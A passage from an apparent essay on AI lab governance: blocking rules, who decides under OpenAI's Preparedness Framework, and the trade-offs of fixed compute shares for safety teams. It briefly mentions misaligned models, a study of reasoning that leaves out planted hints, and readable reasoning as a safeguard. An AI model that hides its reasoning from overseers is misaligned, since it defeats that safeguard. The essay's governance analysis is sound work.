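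A blocking rule delays a training run or a release until specified safety work is complete. Safety staff no longer have to argue that the work deserves compute, because the people who want the release need the work finished. However, the rule gives those people an equally strong incentive to declare the work finished, so it matters a lot who has the authority to do that.

These arrangements can also support one another. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare two ways to slow AI development, a percentage cap on capability research and rules that delay or freeze the use of new models for AI research. They find the cap about as good or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two, because a cap takes effect immediately and a delay or freeze has longer-term benefits. A safety team might likewise want a budget for research this quarter and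 a blocking rule for the next model.

### Who decides under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a blocking rule and sets out who can apply it. Version 2, from April 2025, appears to be the latest published version. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it by August.

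The framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the High level in one of them, OpenAI can deploy it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it says it will "halt further development" until it has specified them.

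A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reads one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or call for stronger protection. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation or accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse these decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees them and can demand reports.

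The framework says the advisory group has no power to "filibuster", because company leaders can decide without it. They also choose its chair and appoint its members for one-year terms. The chief executive, who is under the most pressure to release a model, therefore chooses the advisers and decides whether to follow their advice. The board is the only internal body above the chief executive, and it sees much less of the daily work.

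The standard is flexible as well. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that version 2 does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

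Even so, a rule like this helps a safety team because it makes the chief executive responsible for providing the resources that the framework requires. If the safeguards aren't ready, the chief executive can pay for them, delay the model or take personal responsibility for accepting the risk, knowing that the board may ask why. If there were no rule, the chief executive could refuse a request for chips without taking on that responsibility.

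Astra is an example of the rule in use. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI released the model two days later. The rule had most of its effect earlier, through the August restrictions on internal work. Outsiders can't tell whether the advisory group wanted more time or more compute, because OpenAI has not published the group's recommendation.

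The rule helps much less with research that no release depends on. The team in the earlier invented example, which wanted 60 chips to study why a model's reasoning left out planted hints, would have no automatic claim to them. But the framework lists reasoning that people can read and trust among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model. If OpenAI relied on that safeguard for a release, the team could argue that its study tested whether the safeguard worked. The advisory group can also recommend longer-term investments, which gives a safety team a formal way to make a larger request.

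A blocking rule needs people to run the required tests, and a company can reorganise those people without changing the rule. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The case against fixed shares

Executives have good reason to refuse a guaranteed share of compute, because the team may not be ready to use it. At $2 per chip per hour, 2,000 idle chips waste $672,000 a week while capability researchers wait for machines. The lending term in the draft commitment answers most of this objection, provided that the team can get its chips back in practice. The company should also record lent hours separately so that it can't count them as compute for safety.

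A target also gives people a reason to change the labels instead of the work. Suppose a company spends 4% of its compute on safety research and promises 8%. It could reach 8% by relabelling its instruction-following research from capabilities to safety, without reallocating any compute. To prevent this, the company can apply its new definition to last year's records. If the relabelled research used the same share of compute last year, last year's figure also rises to 8%, which shows that the allocation hasn't changed.

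The objection that separate budgets lead to separate work is harder to answer. A safety team with its own chips may spend years studying small or outdated models, while capability teams decide that safety is someone else's job. A commitment can include access to the newest models, and the safety team can reserve some of its chips for joint projects with the people who train those models. Neither measure obliges capability teams to change their plans. A blocking rule puts more pressure on them, because the next model can't proceed until the two groups agree.

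Finally, a fixed amount of compute may be wrong by the time the team receives it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in training two large language models and found that the compute needed to develop the more demanding ones doubled each year. If safety experiments follow a similar trend, 2,000 chips will support only half as many next year. Committing a percentage of the fleet adjusts for the fleet's growth, but not for a discovery that makes safety work more urgent.

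Lifland distinguishes limits on AI development that always apply from limits that depend on something, such as a risk assessment. A compute commitment can include both kinds. The company might guarantee 2,000 chips every quarter and raise the number to 4,000 whenever a model reaches a specified level of danger or fails a specified test. Executives may accept the higher number more readily while it is hypothetical, and the team would not have to negotiate for more chips right after a bad result.
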